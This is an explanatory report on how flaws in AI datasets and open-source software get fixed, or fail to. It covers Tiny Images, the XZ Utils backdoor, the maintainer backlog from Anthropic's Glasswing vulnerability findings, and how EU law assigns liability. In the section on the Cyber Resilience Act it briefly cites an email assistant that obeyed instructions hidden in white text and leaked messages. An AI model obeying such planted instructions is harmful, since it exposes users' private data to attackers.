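In June 2020 the Massachusetts Institute of Technology permanently withdrew Tiny Images, a collection of about 80 million pictures that its researchers had gathered automatically from the web. Vinay Prabhu and Abeba Birhane had found racist and misogynistic slurs among its labels. People could lawfully look at most of the pictures, unlike the images behind LAION's links. But the creators said that manual inspection could not guarantee the removal of every offensive image, because the collection was too large and the pictures, at 32 pixels wide, were too small. They asked everyone to stop using the collection and delete their copies.

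Withdrawing Tiny Images was quicker than LAION's repair, but it left no cleaned version for users to move to. It also didn't stop the use of datasets derived from Tiny Images. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two small sets of its pictures labelled by hand, remained standard tests for image classifiers. This did little harm because they did not have the offensive labels, but a worse flaw could have survived in the same way. *A Critical Field Guide for Working with Machine Learning Datasets* (2025) calls withdrawn datasets that stay in circulation "zombie datasets" and cites research that traced six popular ones still in use.

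### How often users replace old models and data

Retracted scientific papers can be used to measure this persistence, because journals publish the correction. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (2026) searched for the titles of 38,422 retracted papers in peS2o, a collection of research papers for training language models, and found about 12,229 of them, or one in three. In a sample of 145 that the study confirmed, 115 had no mention of the retraction anywhere in the collection.

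Software projects are also slow to change the models they use. *When AI Models Become Dependencies* (Banyongrakkul, Zahedi and colleagues, 2026) examined 323 projects on GitHub that load open models from Hugging Face. A program listed the models named in each release's code and compared that list with the previous release's. The list changed in 406 of 2,814 comparisons, or about 14%, a third as often as the projects' ordinary software libraries did. Projects mostly added models and seldom replaced them. The method would miss repaired weights uploaded under the old name, so some projects may have received repairs that the study did not count. But the researchers chose mature, active projects, and neglected ones probably change their models even less.

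Sometimes a model is deleted while models derived from it remain. *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (2025) traced which models on Hugging Face were derived from which, and found that 1,612 of 33,870 source models, nearly 5%, had been deleted. Users of a model derived from one of these can't check the original's page for warnings. None of these studies measured how many Hugging Face repositories their owners have abandoned. Many datasets there also have few users who might notice a flaw. *We Need Improved Data Curation and Attribution in AI for Scientific Discovery* (2025) found that 83% had fewer than 100 downloads in 2024.

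Closed models are different because the provider can switch them off. Kim (2026), in *When the Model Retires*, matched 5,139 code changes on GitHub to retirements announced by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The providers had given between two weeks' and a year's notice, but an estimated 82% of the moves away from a retired model came after the shutdown date, when the application had already started to fail. The sample excludes applications that nobody fixed, so the response to the notices was probably weaker than this figure suggests. If most of these developers waited until their product broke, a notice on LAION's website was unlikely to reach everyone with an old copy of the dataset, which would keep working.

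## More flaws found than fixed: Project Glasswing and open-source maintainers

LAION took eight months to repair its dataset, but it had people to do the work. Many open-source projects depend on a single volunteer, and some have no maintainer at all. In 2026 AI models became so good at finding vulnerabilities that these projects began to receive more correct reports than they could handle. Most of this code isn't AI, but AI products depend on it, as other software does.

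### One exhausted maintainer

*Census II*, a 2022 study by the Linux Foundation and Harvard researchers, looked at about 50 of the most widely used open-source packages. In nearly a quarter of them, one developer had contributed more than 80% of the code. Sonatype, which sells tools for managing open-source components, reported in 2023 that nearly one in five of the Java and JavaScript projects actively maintained in 2022 were no longer maintained a year later. A small unmaintained package can be finished and still safe, but if someone finds a flaw in it, nobody is there to accept the fix.

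XZ Utils, a compression tool that comes with almost every version of Linux, had one unpaid maintainer, Lasse Collin. In late 2021 someone using the name Jia Tan began sending in useful patches. The following spring, accounts that nobody has traced to real people complained on the project's mailing list that Collin was too slow and should hand the project over to someone else. Collin replied that long-term mental health problems had limited how much he could do, and that XZ was an unpaid hobby project.

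Jia Tan gradually gained the right to accept changes and publish releases. In February 2024 Jia Tan released a version with a backdoor that let whoever held a secret key run commands on affected machines through their remote login service. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, disclosed it on 29 March after investigating why logins on a test machine took half a second longer than usual. By then the backdoor had reached test versions of several Linux systems but almost no stable versions.

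The XZ attack took skill and more than two years of patience, but it depended on a tired volunteer who needed help. Many companies shipped XZ in their products, but none had a duty to help. An honest researcher who sends such a maintainer forty correct bug reports adds to the same strain.

### From suspected flaw to published flaw

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026. The project gave about 50 partners access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had not released to the public because it could help attackers. The partners could use the model to search their own software for vulnerabilities, and Anthropic also ran it on more than 1,000 open-source projects that belonged to other people.

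According to Anthropic's public dashboard (2026), the model first produces a "candidate" in one of those projects, a crash or suspected vulnerability that nobody has checked. One of six outside security firms then tries to reproduce it and judges how severe it is. If the flaw is real, the firm writes a private report for the maintainers, who design and release a patch. Maintainers who want all the findings at once can ask Anthropic for reports that no firm has reviewed.

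Anthropic normally publishes the details of a flaw after 90 days, or around 45 days after a patch if one arrives sooner, so that users have time to install it. Until then, it lists many findings in a public ledger as hashes, digital fingerprints that reveal nothing about the flaw. Once the details are published, anyone can check them against the hash to see whether Anthropic has changed them since listing it.

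### Seventy-five patches in May

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported the first results on 22 May. The model had flagged 23,019 possible flaws in open-source projects and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. Reviewers, nearly all from the outside firms, had assessed 1,752 of those 6,202 and judged 90.6% to be real, but only 62.4% to be high or critical.

By then Anthropic had told maintainers about an estimated 530 serious bugs, some of them unreviewed, and maintainers had patched 75. Another 827 confirmed flaws had not yet been reported. Serious bugs took an average of two weeks to patch, and some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down.

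Anthropic offered three explanations for the low number of patches. Many reports were still within the 90-day window. Some maintainers fix a flaw without publishing a notice, so Anthropic can miss the repair. The reports also added work for maintainers who already had too much to do.

Businesses fixed flaws much faster. Customers of Claude Security, a new Anthropic tool that scans a company's own code and proposes fixes, used it to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks. Anthropic attributes this speed largely to businesses fixing their own code, whereas open-source fixes usually need volunteers who work through coordinated disclosure. The comparison is rough, because Anthropic doesn't say how many of the 2,100 were serious.

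Mozilla's results suggest that the backlog of unfixed flaws has more to do with staffing than with software being open source. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in a single version of its open-source Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview. It employs engineers to maintain Firefox, so it could check the findings and make the repairs without waiting for volunteers to find time.

### How many flaws had maintainers fixed by November?

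The dashboard's totals for flaws of every severity rose sharply over the next five months. Openwall (2026), which runs a security mailing list, recorded the May figures for reports and patches.

| | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patches Anthropic knew of | 97 | 629 |

VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) gives a much bleaker count. VulnCheck researcher Patrick Garrity found that Anthropic had made only 7,349 of the 37,966 findings public in its ledger and had marked just 217 as fixed. He called this a "staggering failure". VulnCheck sells vulnerability data and benefits when a free public record looks unreliable, while Anthropic sells the model and benefits when the project looks like a success.

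The repair rate of 0.6% (217 repairs out of 37,966 candidate flaws) means very little, because maintainers cannot fix flaws they have not heard about, and Anthropic had reported only 5,087. Outside firms had reviewed 6,376 of the candidates, so an unknown number of the rest are false alarms. The 7,349 findings listed as "public" are also mostly secret, because the ledger withholds a project's name until the disclosure window closes.

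The ledger also misses repairs. On the same date, Anthropic's dashboard showed 629 patches, nearly three times as many. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) pointed out that in September the dashboard already showed 421 patches and the ledger only 202. Garrity suspected that nobody had checked the ledger carefully. By searching public advisories and code changes, VulnCheck traced 442 CVEs to Anthropic, twice the number of fixes in the ledger. The CVE count is also an inexact measure of repairs, because some of Anthropic's findings received two CVE numbers and maintainers sometimes release a fix without requesting one.

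The share of reported flaws that had been patched is a better measure, and it was 12% on Anthropic's figures. This understates how many flaws maintainers will eventually fix, because many of the reports were recent. But even if all 629 patches had gone to the 1,596 flaws that maintainers knew about by 22 May, about 60% of those early reports would still have no recorded patch more than five months later. Some of those reports were duplicates, some described flaws that maintainers had decided not to fix, and some repairs went unrecorded, but a large backlog probably remains.

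Anthropic's backlog of unreported candidate flaws is growing too. In June, *Observations on Anthropic’s Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* (Garrity, 2026) estimated that reporting all the remaining candidates would take 2.4 years at the pace of the first two months. The number of unreported candidates has since risen from about 21,400 to 32,900. While a flaw goes unreported, an attacker may also discover it.

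VulnCheck sees evidence of this in the ledger's duplicates, which rose from two in September to more than 1,600 in November. But Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a flaw that matches another of Anthropic's own findings, so the increase is weak evidence of what outsiders had discovered. Better evidence is that, of the flaws whose details were public by September, maintainers had patched 18 before Anthropic reported them.

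VulnCheck also found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 CVEs. Most of the flaws may never have been very dangerous, or maintainers may have fixed the dangerous ones in time, but we can't tell which from the count.

### A correct report still takes time

In March 2026, maintainers complained of AI-written reports that lacked detail or described no real error, according to Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (2026). By then curl, a data-transfer tool built into many kinds of devices, had stopped paying bounties because it received so many bad reports. The reports have since improved, and Daniel Stenberg, who leads curl, now finds them "typically accurate and correct, even if much too wordy" (Stenberg (2026), in *ignore the slop*).

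Better reports have not reduced the workload, because maintainers can quickly dismiss nonsense but have to investigate plausible claims. *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the OpenSSL team's security inbox went from about nine messages a month to about 70. Linus Torvalds said in May that the Linux kernel's private security list had become "almost entirely unmanageable" because different researchers were running the same AI tools and reporting the same flaws.

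A maintainer of ImageMagick, an image-processing program, said that reading and understanding one security report usually took 30 minutes to an hour. At that speed, 70 reports a month would take 35 to 70 hours before anyone wrote any code. Stenberg (2025), in *From suspicion to published curl CVE*, wrote that assessing a report took from hours to several days and usually involved several of curl's seven security volunteers and staff.

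Some projects have stopped for a while. The team that assigns CVEs for the OpenJS Foundation, home to many JavaScript projects, paused its security work from 17 September to 6 October. Gascón (2026), in *Newsletter #017*, explains that unpaid volunteers do most of the triage and patching for JavaScript software. No emergency came up during the break. The team published a record 34 CVEs that September, all before the break began.

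Stenberg notes that the law generally doesn't require curl to fix flaws. The project keeps going because its maintainers care about its users and its reputation, and because several of them sell support contracts that promise secure releases. Through those contracts, curl has customers who pay for repairs, which most small projects lack. Even so, its main maintainers said in October that they were close to their limit.

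### Cash, credits and who can use them

AI companies, foundations and security firms have since tried several ways to reduce maintainers' work, each of which takes over a different task.

| Remedy | Cost it reduces | Who still makes the repair |
|---|---|---|
| Cash grants | Wages for triage and patching | Maintainers, or engineers hired with the money |
| AI credits | Computing for scans and draft patches | Maintainers, who have to review the drafts |
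| Unreviewed AI scans | Searching, and waiting for outside reviewers | Maintainers, who also do the triage |
| Public handling of minor flaws | Secrecy, and some of the triage | Maintainers, with any outsiders who help |
| Reports checked by experts | Triage and part of the design of the fix | Maintainers |
| Paid clearing houses | Separate repairs by each customer | The clearing house for its customers, maintainers for everyone else |

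Cash is the most flexible of these because a project can use it to pay someone to work. Anthropic gave $4 million directly to open-source security organisations. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and other companies pledged $12.5 million to two security programmes at the Linux Foundation, according to ITPro's *Big tech is clamping down on open source ‘AI slop’ reports*.

In August, Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced a larger fund of $35 million, in credits for using Claude rather than cash. The grants are for patching flaws in widely used projects, automating scans and patches in ways that others can copy, and redesigning software to prevent whole classes of attack. Claude can draft a patch, but someone who knows the project has to check that it doesn't break anything. TNW's *Anthropic will give defenders what its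 strongest model finds* (2026) objects that credits help only projects that already have people to use them. Credits don't give a maintainer with two free hours a week any more time, though a good draft patch might help them get more done in those hours.

Some survey evidence favours paying for dedicated staff. In a Linux Foundation survey of 308 people who work on software security, 43% of teams with a dedicated role or team for AI threats fixed most new alerts right away, compared with 23% of teams without one. These figures come from *The AI Security Gap Hiding in Software Maintenance* (OpenSSF, 2026), an article by the head of ActiveState, one of the survey's sponsors. Teams that can afford such a role probably have more of other resources too, so the role may not explain the whole difference.

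### Forty-five findings for curl

Anthropic's human reviewers were the other bottleneck. By October they had checked only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidate flaws, according to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026). The service, OSS Scanner, scans a project for free and sends the results straight to the maintainers without human review. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* page recommends it for projects that can already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws. The scanner's reports explain how to reproduce each flaw and sometimes include a patch. A 90-day deadline applies only if Anthropic later validates the finding.

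Before the launch, professional testers assessed 97 findings that an early version had rated high or critical. They judged that 85 met Anthropic's standard for disclosure, 11 were real but duplicated known issues or other findings, and one was wrong. *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (Pogorelec, 2026) also quotes Anton Arapov of the OpenSSL Corporation, who found Anthropic's reports as good as those written by people, and sometimes better. A report with a working exploit saves the most time, because an engineer can run the exploit and see at once whether the flaw is real.

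curl's experience was less impressive. On 5 November it received an automated email with 45 claimed vulnerabilities, of which the scanner rated one medium and 44 low, plus 23 ordinary bugs (Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*). Four days later, VulnCheck counted 34 of the claims on curl's public tracker. The maintainers had decided that 19 were not vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low severity and not yet assessed nine. So they had accepted about a quarter of the claims they had ruled on. If each ruling took two hours, curl spent 50 hours to confirm six minor vulnerabilities.

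This doesn't contradict the earlier test, which covered only findings rated high or critical. curl is also one of the most closely inspected open-source projects, so few easily found flaws remain. A rejected claim may still describe a real bug, since curl's "vuln:NONE" label means only that the bug poses little or no security risk (Stenberg (2026), in *Scrutinize our assessments*). Whether something is a vulnerability often depends on what a project promises its users, and a scanner can easily misjudge that. In a set of findings Garrity reviewed in September, Claude had rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers had given those ratings to only 51.3%.

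Stenberg did not regret signing up. He reasoned that someone else with a capable model would probably have found and reported the same problems. On that view, it is better to receive the reports in one large batch from a known sender than one at a time from dozens of strangers.

curl also changed how it handles reports. Since 26 October it has asked people to report low- and medium-severity vulnerabilities in public, and it keeps only the serious ones private. Stenberg (2026), in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, calls this a survival strategy. Outsiders can now help assess a claim, write the notice and trace when the flaw first appeared, and a researcher can see whether somebody has already reported it. Attackers can read the tracker too. That seems an acceptable risk for minor flaws, provided the maintainers judge severity correctly.

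A foundation can do some of this work for its members. In August the Apache Software Foundation used Claude Mythos 5 to scan 230 of its code repositories in three days. According to the foundation's *Security scanning at Foundation scale* (2026), its security team wanted to run the scans on terms set by the projects, with enough background on each project to make the results worth reading. The findings still went to the individual projects for repair.

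### Ninety-nine checked reports

In a pilot called Codename MDASH, GitHub and its owner, Microsoft, had people screen AI scanner findings before they reached open-source maintainers. They reduced thousands of raw findings to 99 private reports for six projects (Wolf and Cochran, 2026, *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*). Two of the six, AutoGPT and FastMCP, are tools for building AI agents.

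A Microsoft model did the first scan, and GitHub's security team removed duplicates. Seven Microsoft researchers then confirmed by hand that each flaw was real and worked out a specific solution for it. By 15 November the maintainers had fixed 55 of the 99 flaws, and 14 of the fixes had reached an official release, according to the Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒's *開源維護者苦於抓漏 微軟攜手 GitHub 推修復建議試驗* (2026).

That 56% is far above the 12% of Anthropic's reported flaws with a known patch, probably partly because the reports had been checked and included a proposed solution. But all six projects had already received money from a GitHub security fund, so they may have been better organised than most. The other 41 fixes protected hardly anyone yet, because they weren't in the official releases that most users install. Many users also put off installing fixes after they are released. In the Linux Foundation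 survey, the most common reason for postponing a fix was the risk of breaking something, named by 28% of respondents, while 22% said they lacked time.

Expert checking is also hard to expand. The researchers spent about two days on each project. The same team would need more than five years to work through the 680 projects on Anthropic's dashboard one at a time, and the projects would keep adding code. A maintainer of Netty, one of the six projects, said that finding vulnerabilities was no longer the bottleneck and that repair depended entirely on maintainers' limited time. The pilot saved maintainers some time, but they still had to review and release each change.

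### Fixes for subscribers first

Some companies would rather pay someone else to fix flaws. Chainguard, a software security company, told Poireault that banks had used AI to find vulnerabilities they were not equipped to fix. Chainguard launched a project called Athena in June. IBM and Red Hat announced Project Lightwell in May for Red Hat's business customers who use open-source packages with known risks. The Linux Foundation and a group of financial firms started similar efforts. The US government plans a vulnerability clearing house, called Gold Eagle, for open-source software and critical infrastructure.

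A clearing house collects reports, removes duplicates and arranges or writes the patches. A paid one can also discourage free riding by giving its subscribers fixes before the public gets them.

But firms will buy the head start only if it is long enough to save them more than they pay. In the earlier example, a hundred firms sharing a $220,000 repair would each pay $2,200. A firm that expected to lose only $250 by waiting for the public release wouldn't subscribe. With a thousand firms, the price would fall to $220 and the firm would subscribe. A clearing house with few customers would be tempted to lengthen the delay, leaving everyone who hadn't paid, including small charities and public hospitals, exposed for longer.

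Early fixes can also leak. An attacker who subscribes, or who breaks into a subscriber's network, can use the repaired code to find the flaw in everyone else's copies. This becomes more likely as the number of subscribers grows. Many open-source licences also let subscribers pass on the repaired code, so the clearing house may struggle to keep the fixes exclusive.

Subscribers have a reason to want the fix in the official version. If it stays in a private copy, the clearing house has to add it again to every new release, and subscribers come to depend on that service. European law will require manufacturers to share certain fixes with the component's maintainers. But a maintainer who receives a finished patch still has to test, merge and release it, often for no pay.

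## How European law divides responsibility for flawed open-source software and AI

Paid clearing houses can take some repair work off maintainers, but no one has a legal duty to pay for the rest. European lawmakers have decided not to impose that duty on volunteers, and have put most of the responsibility on businesses that build free components into the products they sell.

Three European laws divide responsibility for flawed open-source software and AI. The Cyber Resilience Act sets security duties for products that contain software, and authorities can fine companies that neglect these duties. The Product Liability Directive lets injured people claim compensation. The AI Act regulates risky uses of AI and sets duties for developers of general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. The laws take effect in stages.

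| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | AI Act duties for developers of general-purpose models |
| 11 September 2026 | Cyber Resilience Act duty to report exploited vulnerabilities |
| 9 December 2026 | New product liability rules, for products first supplied from that day |
| 2 December 2027 | AI Act duties for stand-alone high-risk systems |
| 11 December 2027 | Most other duties under the Cyber Resilience Act |

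Two of these dates have changed. The duties for high-risk AI were due to start in August 2026, but lawmakers postponed them in a regulation that came into force on 27 July, according to the law firm Cooley. The European Parliament (2026) gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for stand-alone systems. The date for AI built into products covered by other safety laws is later still. The liability directive originally covered products supplied "after" 9 December 2026, but a correction means it now includes products supplied on that day, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026).

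### What manufacturers must do about flaws in free components

Under the European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024), a manufacturer is anyone who develops a product, or has it developed, and markets it under their own name. The product can be free, as long as the manufacturer supplies it in the course of a commercial activity. An integrator that sells software containing other people's code is therefore a manufacturer and is responsible for the whole product.

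Before release, the manufacturer must exercise "due diligence" over the components it takes from others, including free ones. It might check that a library gets regular security updates, look it up in a public database of vulnerabilities or run extra tests. The Act requires more checking for riskier components. The finished product must have no known exploitable vulnerabilities and be secure in its default settings.

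After release, the manufacturer must handle vulnerabilities for a support period of at least five years, or for the product's expected life if that is shorter. It must fix them "without delay", normally at no charge to users, even when the faulty code came from a volunteer. It must also report the vulnerability to whoever maintains the component and give them the code of any fix it has written, though the maintainer doesn't have to accept the fix.

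Only the Act's reporting duties apply so far, and it cannot require a company to repair its product until December 2027. A company that learns attackers are exploiting a flaw in a library inside its app must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours of learning this and a fuller notice within 72 hours. It must also tell the affected users. A final report is due within 14 days of a fix or other protective measure becoming available, so that report has no deadline until one exists.

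The reporting duties cover products already on the market, but the repair duties will not apply to products supplied before 11 December 2027 unless someone substantially modifies them. A security patch usually doesn't count as a substantial modification, and many products in use in 2028 will therefore fall outside the repair duties.

A company that breaks the main rules can be fined up to €15 million or 2.5% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €2 billion, the maximum is €50 million.

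These rules could have changed the argument over Ray, which Anyscale maintained was meant only for closed networks. Under the Act, a manufacturer must assess the risks of "reasonably foreseeable use" as well as intended use, and after the attacks of 2024 it was easy to foresee that some deployers would expose their clusters. The Act also lists authentication among its protections. A "disputed" label in the CVE catalogue would not settle the matter, because the Act's definition of a vulnerability depends on whether an attacker can exploit the weakness, not on whether the vendor agrees.

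Anyscale would have these duties only if its supply of Ray counts as commercial. It gives Ray away but also sells a hosted version. The Act's recitals, which explain how to read its rules, give free software supplied through a platform on which the manufacturer sells other services as an example of commercial supply. A regulator could use that example against Anyscale, though Anyscale could reply that it earns its money from hosting and not from Ray itself.

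### Stewards, volunteers and hosting platforms

A volunteer who publishes free software without making money from it has no duties under the Act, and neither does someone who contributes code to another person's project. Lasse Collin, the unpaid maintainer of XZ Utils, would not have had to fix anything or answer emails. Financial support from manufacturers does not by itself make a project commercial. A non-profit that spends all its earnings after costs on its non-profit aims is also exempt from the manufacturer's duties.

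Supplying free software can also become commercial if the maintainer charges more than cost for technical support, collects personal data for purposes other than improving the software, or accepts donations that exceed the project's costs while intending to make a profit. This could affect projects like curl, whose main maintainers sell support contracts. If a profitable contract brought five years of legal duties towards every user, some maintainers would be better off staying unpaid, even though overworked projects need paid maintainers. The European Commission's *Commission publishes new guidance to support timely Cyber Resilience Act implementation* announced guidance in July 2026 that covers free software, among other subjects, and includes 67 practical examples. The guidance isn't binding, so a court could take a different view.

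The Act creates a category between volunteers and manufacturers called the "open-source software steward". A steward must be an organisation, not an individual, that gives lasting support to particular free software meant for commercial use and keeps it viable. Software foundations are the obvious example, but a company that publishes free software without selling it can also be a steward.

A steward has to write a cybersecurity policy that encourages developers to handle vulnerabilities well and share what they find. It has to cooperate with the authorities and show them the policy on request. If it takes part in developing the software, it also has to report vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting. It doesn't have to repair them, and authorities cannot fine it for any breach of the Act. According to OpenSSF's *Guide to the EU CRA Sept 11 Deadline for Manufacturers* (2026), stewards'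 duties start in December 2027, so the September deadline did not apply to them.

OpenSSF, a Linux Foundation body for open-source security, also warns maintainers that manufacturers may meanwhile contact them for information and help after tracing an exploited flaw to their free component. The manufacturer remains responsible, but several companies could contact the same volunteer at once, each with 24 hours to report the flaw.

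GitHub and Hugging Face have even fewer duties under the Act. Hosting free software on an open repository does not count as supplying it, so a platform does not have to check uploads or warn people who have downloaded them. It would have such duties only for software it supplied commercially itself.

### How far the Cyber Resilience Act reaches AI models

The Act defines software as computer code. A model's weights are numbers, not code, so it is uncertain whether a file of weights counts as a product on its own. The law is clearer when a company sells an app that contains a model, because the manufacturer's duties cover the whole product, including its components.

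A model that runs on a remote server counts as part of the product if the manufacturer designed it, or had it designed, and the product could not work without it. A company that builds a chatbot app around its own model therefore has to secure the model too. If the app relies on another company's independently developed cloud service, that service generally falls outside the Act.

The Cyber Resilience Act covers only security flaws. The email assistant that obeyed instructions hidden in white text would have had a vulnerability, because an attacker could use it to steal messages. A hiring model that gives women lower scores has a serious flaw, but the Act does not address it.

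The duty to repair "without delay" also suits code better than models. In seminar slides on the Act, Garberding (2026) estimates that fine-tuning takes days but only reduces the risk, while full retraining could work but takes weeks to months. A manufacturer could add a filter in the meantime, but it is not yet clear how long authorities would accept one in place of a repair.

### When flawed software injures someone

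Fines under the Cyber Resilience Act go to governments. Injured people can seek compensation under the European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), which makes manufacturers strictly liable. Lawyers disagreed about whether software was a product under the 1985 directive it replaces.

Software is now a product whether it runs on a device, in the cloud or as an online service. The passage that says this, reproduced by the legal database Lexaris, also treats the provider of an AI system as a manufacturer. Information is not a product, so the rules do not cover the contents of an e-book or source code as such, and they probably wouldn't cover a list of links like LAION's.

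A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Only people can claim, not companies, so the directive would not have helped the companies whose Ray clusters attackers captured. People can recover losses from death, physical injury and medically recognised psychological harm, and from damage to private property or the loss of personal files. The directive covers property damage of any amount (Covington, 2025). It would not help a job applicant rejected by biased software, because it does not cover the loss of a job.

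The directive excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity (EU Monitor, *Considerations on COM(2022)495*). Supplying free software in exchange for personal data can count as commercial, according to a chart by the privacy association IAPP (2024).

The exclusion protects volunteers but doesn't extend to businesses that use their code. If a manufacturer builds a free library into a commercial product and a defect in the library injures someone, the manufacturer is liable as if it had written the library. If another business supplied the component commercially, both businesses are liable, and the injured person can claim the full amount from either. The one that pays can try to recover a share from the other, unless the supplier is a very small software company and the manufacturer gave up that right in their contract.

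Manufacturers of ordinary goods can usually escape liability by showing that the defect did not exist when they put the product on the market. That defence does not work for a missing safety update if the manufacturer could still have supplied one. The recitals of the Cyber Resilience Act confirm that a manufacturer can be liable for a lack of security updates. But if the manufacturer releases an update and the owner doesn't install it, the manufacturer is not liable for harm that the update would have prevented.

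### How the directive makes claims easier to prove

The injured person still has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. This could make the right to compensation worthless to someone who cannot inspect the software, so the directive helps claimants in several ways.

A court can order the company to disclose evidence. According to Reed Smith, it can also require the company to present the evidence in an understandable form, which may mean organising the material instead of just handing over raw files. The court presumes that the product was defective if the company refuses to disclose the evidence, if the product obviously malfunctioned in normal use, or if it broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred.

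The last presumption connects the two laws. Suppose a smart lock contains a library with a known vulnerability, the manufacturer ignores it, and a burglar exploits it to get in and injures the owner. The manufacturer would have broken the Cyber Resilience Act's repair duty, and the owner could use that breach to establish a defect. The manufacturer would owe the same compensation even though the burglar also caused the injury.

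If technical complexity makes a defect, or its link to the damage, excessively difficult to prove, the claimant only has to show that it is likely. The manufacturer can then try to prove otherwise. AI systems are an obvious use for this rule, though courts will have to decide what counts as "excessively" difficult. Reed Smith reports that the Finnish and Swedish proposals use less demanding language than the directive, and that courts may have to decide whether the directive allows this.

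Manufacturers keep one important defence. They are not liable if the state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. The test is what anyone could have discovered, not what a small company could afford to look for, so an integrator would find it hard to use the defence for a bug that an outside researcher had already found. Member states may depart from this rule in some circumstances, and Finland plans to keep excluding the defence altogether.

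### Which countries have changed their laws

Member states have to write the directive into their own laws by 9 December 2026. Around mid-August, Reed Smith found that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Another 12 countries had drafts, seven had taken early steps, and it knew of no public progress in Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal or Spain.

Germany has since joined the first group, and its new law applies from 9 December (Hesse, 2026, *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*). Austria's public consultation closed on 12 November, but by 4 December the government had not yet sent a bill to parliament (Januschewsky, 2026, *Neue Produkthaftung*). At least four countries were therefore ready, and probably more, since the Dutch and Slovak bills were already before their parliaments in August.

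The delay matters because an injured person generally cannot rely on the directive itself against a private company. In a country that misses the deadline, judges have to interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can, but they cannot rewrite that law. A claimant there may have to argue again about whether software is a product. Even in a country that meets the deadline, the old rules still apply to products supplied before 9 December.

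### What the AI Act asks of open developers

The AI Act exempts AI systems released under free and open-source licences, unless they are high-risk, such as those used in hiring or to sort emergency patients, or involve practices that the Act bans. The Act's transparency rules also still apply to open systems. For example, an open-source chatbot has to tell people that they are talking to a machine.

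A separate exemption covers general-purpose models. Their developers normally have to write technical documentation for regulators and give integrators information about what the model can and cannot do. A developer can skip both if it releases the model under a free licence and publishes its weights, its architecture and information on how to use it. It must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. It loses the exemption if it charges for the model or otherwise makes money from it. The Commission's 2025 guidelines also exclude licences that allow only research use.

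The largest models get no such exemption. The law presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations poses "systemic risk", and its developer must assess and reduce that risk whether or not the weights are public. Developers can follow the code of practice for general-purpose AI as one way to show that they comply.

The exemption for smaller models can complicate repairs, because it excuses an open developer from explaining the model's limits to the integrators who will be liable for the products they build with it. The weights alone often don't reveal why a model misbehaves, and a summary of the training data may be too general to help, even though lawmakers could reasonably assume that people can examine an open model for themselves.

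Someone who changes a model can become its provider and take on the provider's duties. For general-purpose models, the Commission's guidelines use a rough threshold of one-third of the computing power that went into the original. If the original took 3 × 10²⁴ operations, another company would reach the threshold by using 10²⁴ to modify it. A company that fine-tuned it with 10²¹ operations, about 0.03% of the original, would have no new duties for the model. A company that reached the threshold would have duties only for its own changes.

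The rules for complete systems depend on purpose, not computing power. Anyone who substantially modifies a high-risk system, puts their own name on one, or turns an ordinary system to a high-risk use becomes the provider. A hospital that adapted a general chatbot to rank emergency patients would take on the provider's full duties, including risk management, testing and monitoring after release, even if it had not changed the model's weights.

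### Who would pay the clinic's patient?

In the clinic example, a free software library cut off the ends of long medical notes. A patient whose worst symptom was in the missing lines waited for hours and suffered serious harm. Suppose this happens in a country that has adopted the directive, with a triage product that came onto the market in 2027.

The Cyber Resilience Act would not help. It excludes products covered by the EU's medical device rules, which set their own requirements for managing risks and probably cover software that decides how urgently a patient needs care. The cut-off notes are also a safety flaw rather than a security flaw, because no attacker was involved.

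**The integrator** is the best party for the patient to sue. It sold the triage product under its own name, so it is liable for the defect even though volunteers wrote the faulty library. It could argue that an urgency rating is information and not a product, but this looks weak because the patient is complaining about software that lost part of its input. It also could not easily claim that the defect was undiscoverable, since a report had been on the library's public bug tracker for eight months. A contract with the clinic could not take away the patient's claim.

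The patient could ask the court for the product's logs and test records, and would benefit from the rules on complex evidence. The harder question may be medical, because the software didn't cause the harm if the patient would have suffered it even with prompt treatment.

**The model's developer** is liable only if it supplied the weights commercially, for instance to attract customers to a paid service. Even then, it could answer that its model never received the missing lines. The patient would have to argue that a medical model is itself defective if it gives a confident rating without checking that the note is complete. The researcher had also written to the developer, so the developer's failure to publish a warning could support a negligence claim under national law.

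**The volunteers** are outside the directive because they earned nothing from the library. They confirmed the bug and then left it unfixed for eight months, so a patient could try to sue them for negligence under national law. The patient would have to persuade a court that unpaid programmers owed a duty of care to patients of a clinic they had never heard of. The volunteers would also be less able to pay than the integrator.

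**The hosting platform** is in a similar position. The directive can make an online marketplace liable if it leads consumers to believe that it is selling the product itself, but a site that offers free files for download does not do that. A negligence claim is also weak, because nobody had told the platform about the flaw.

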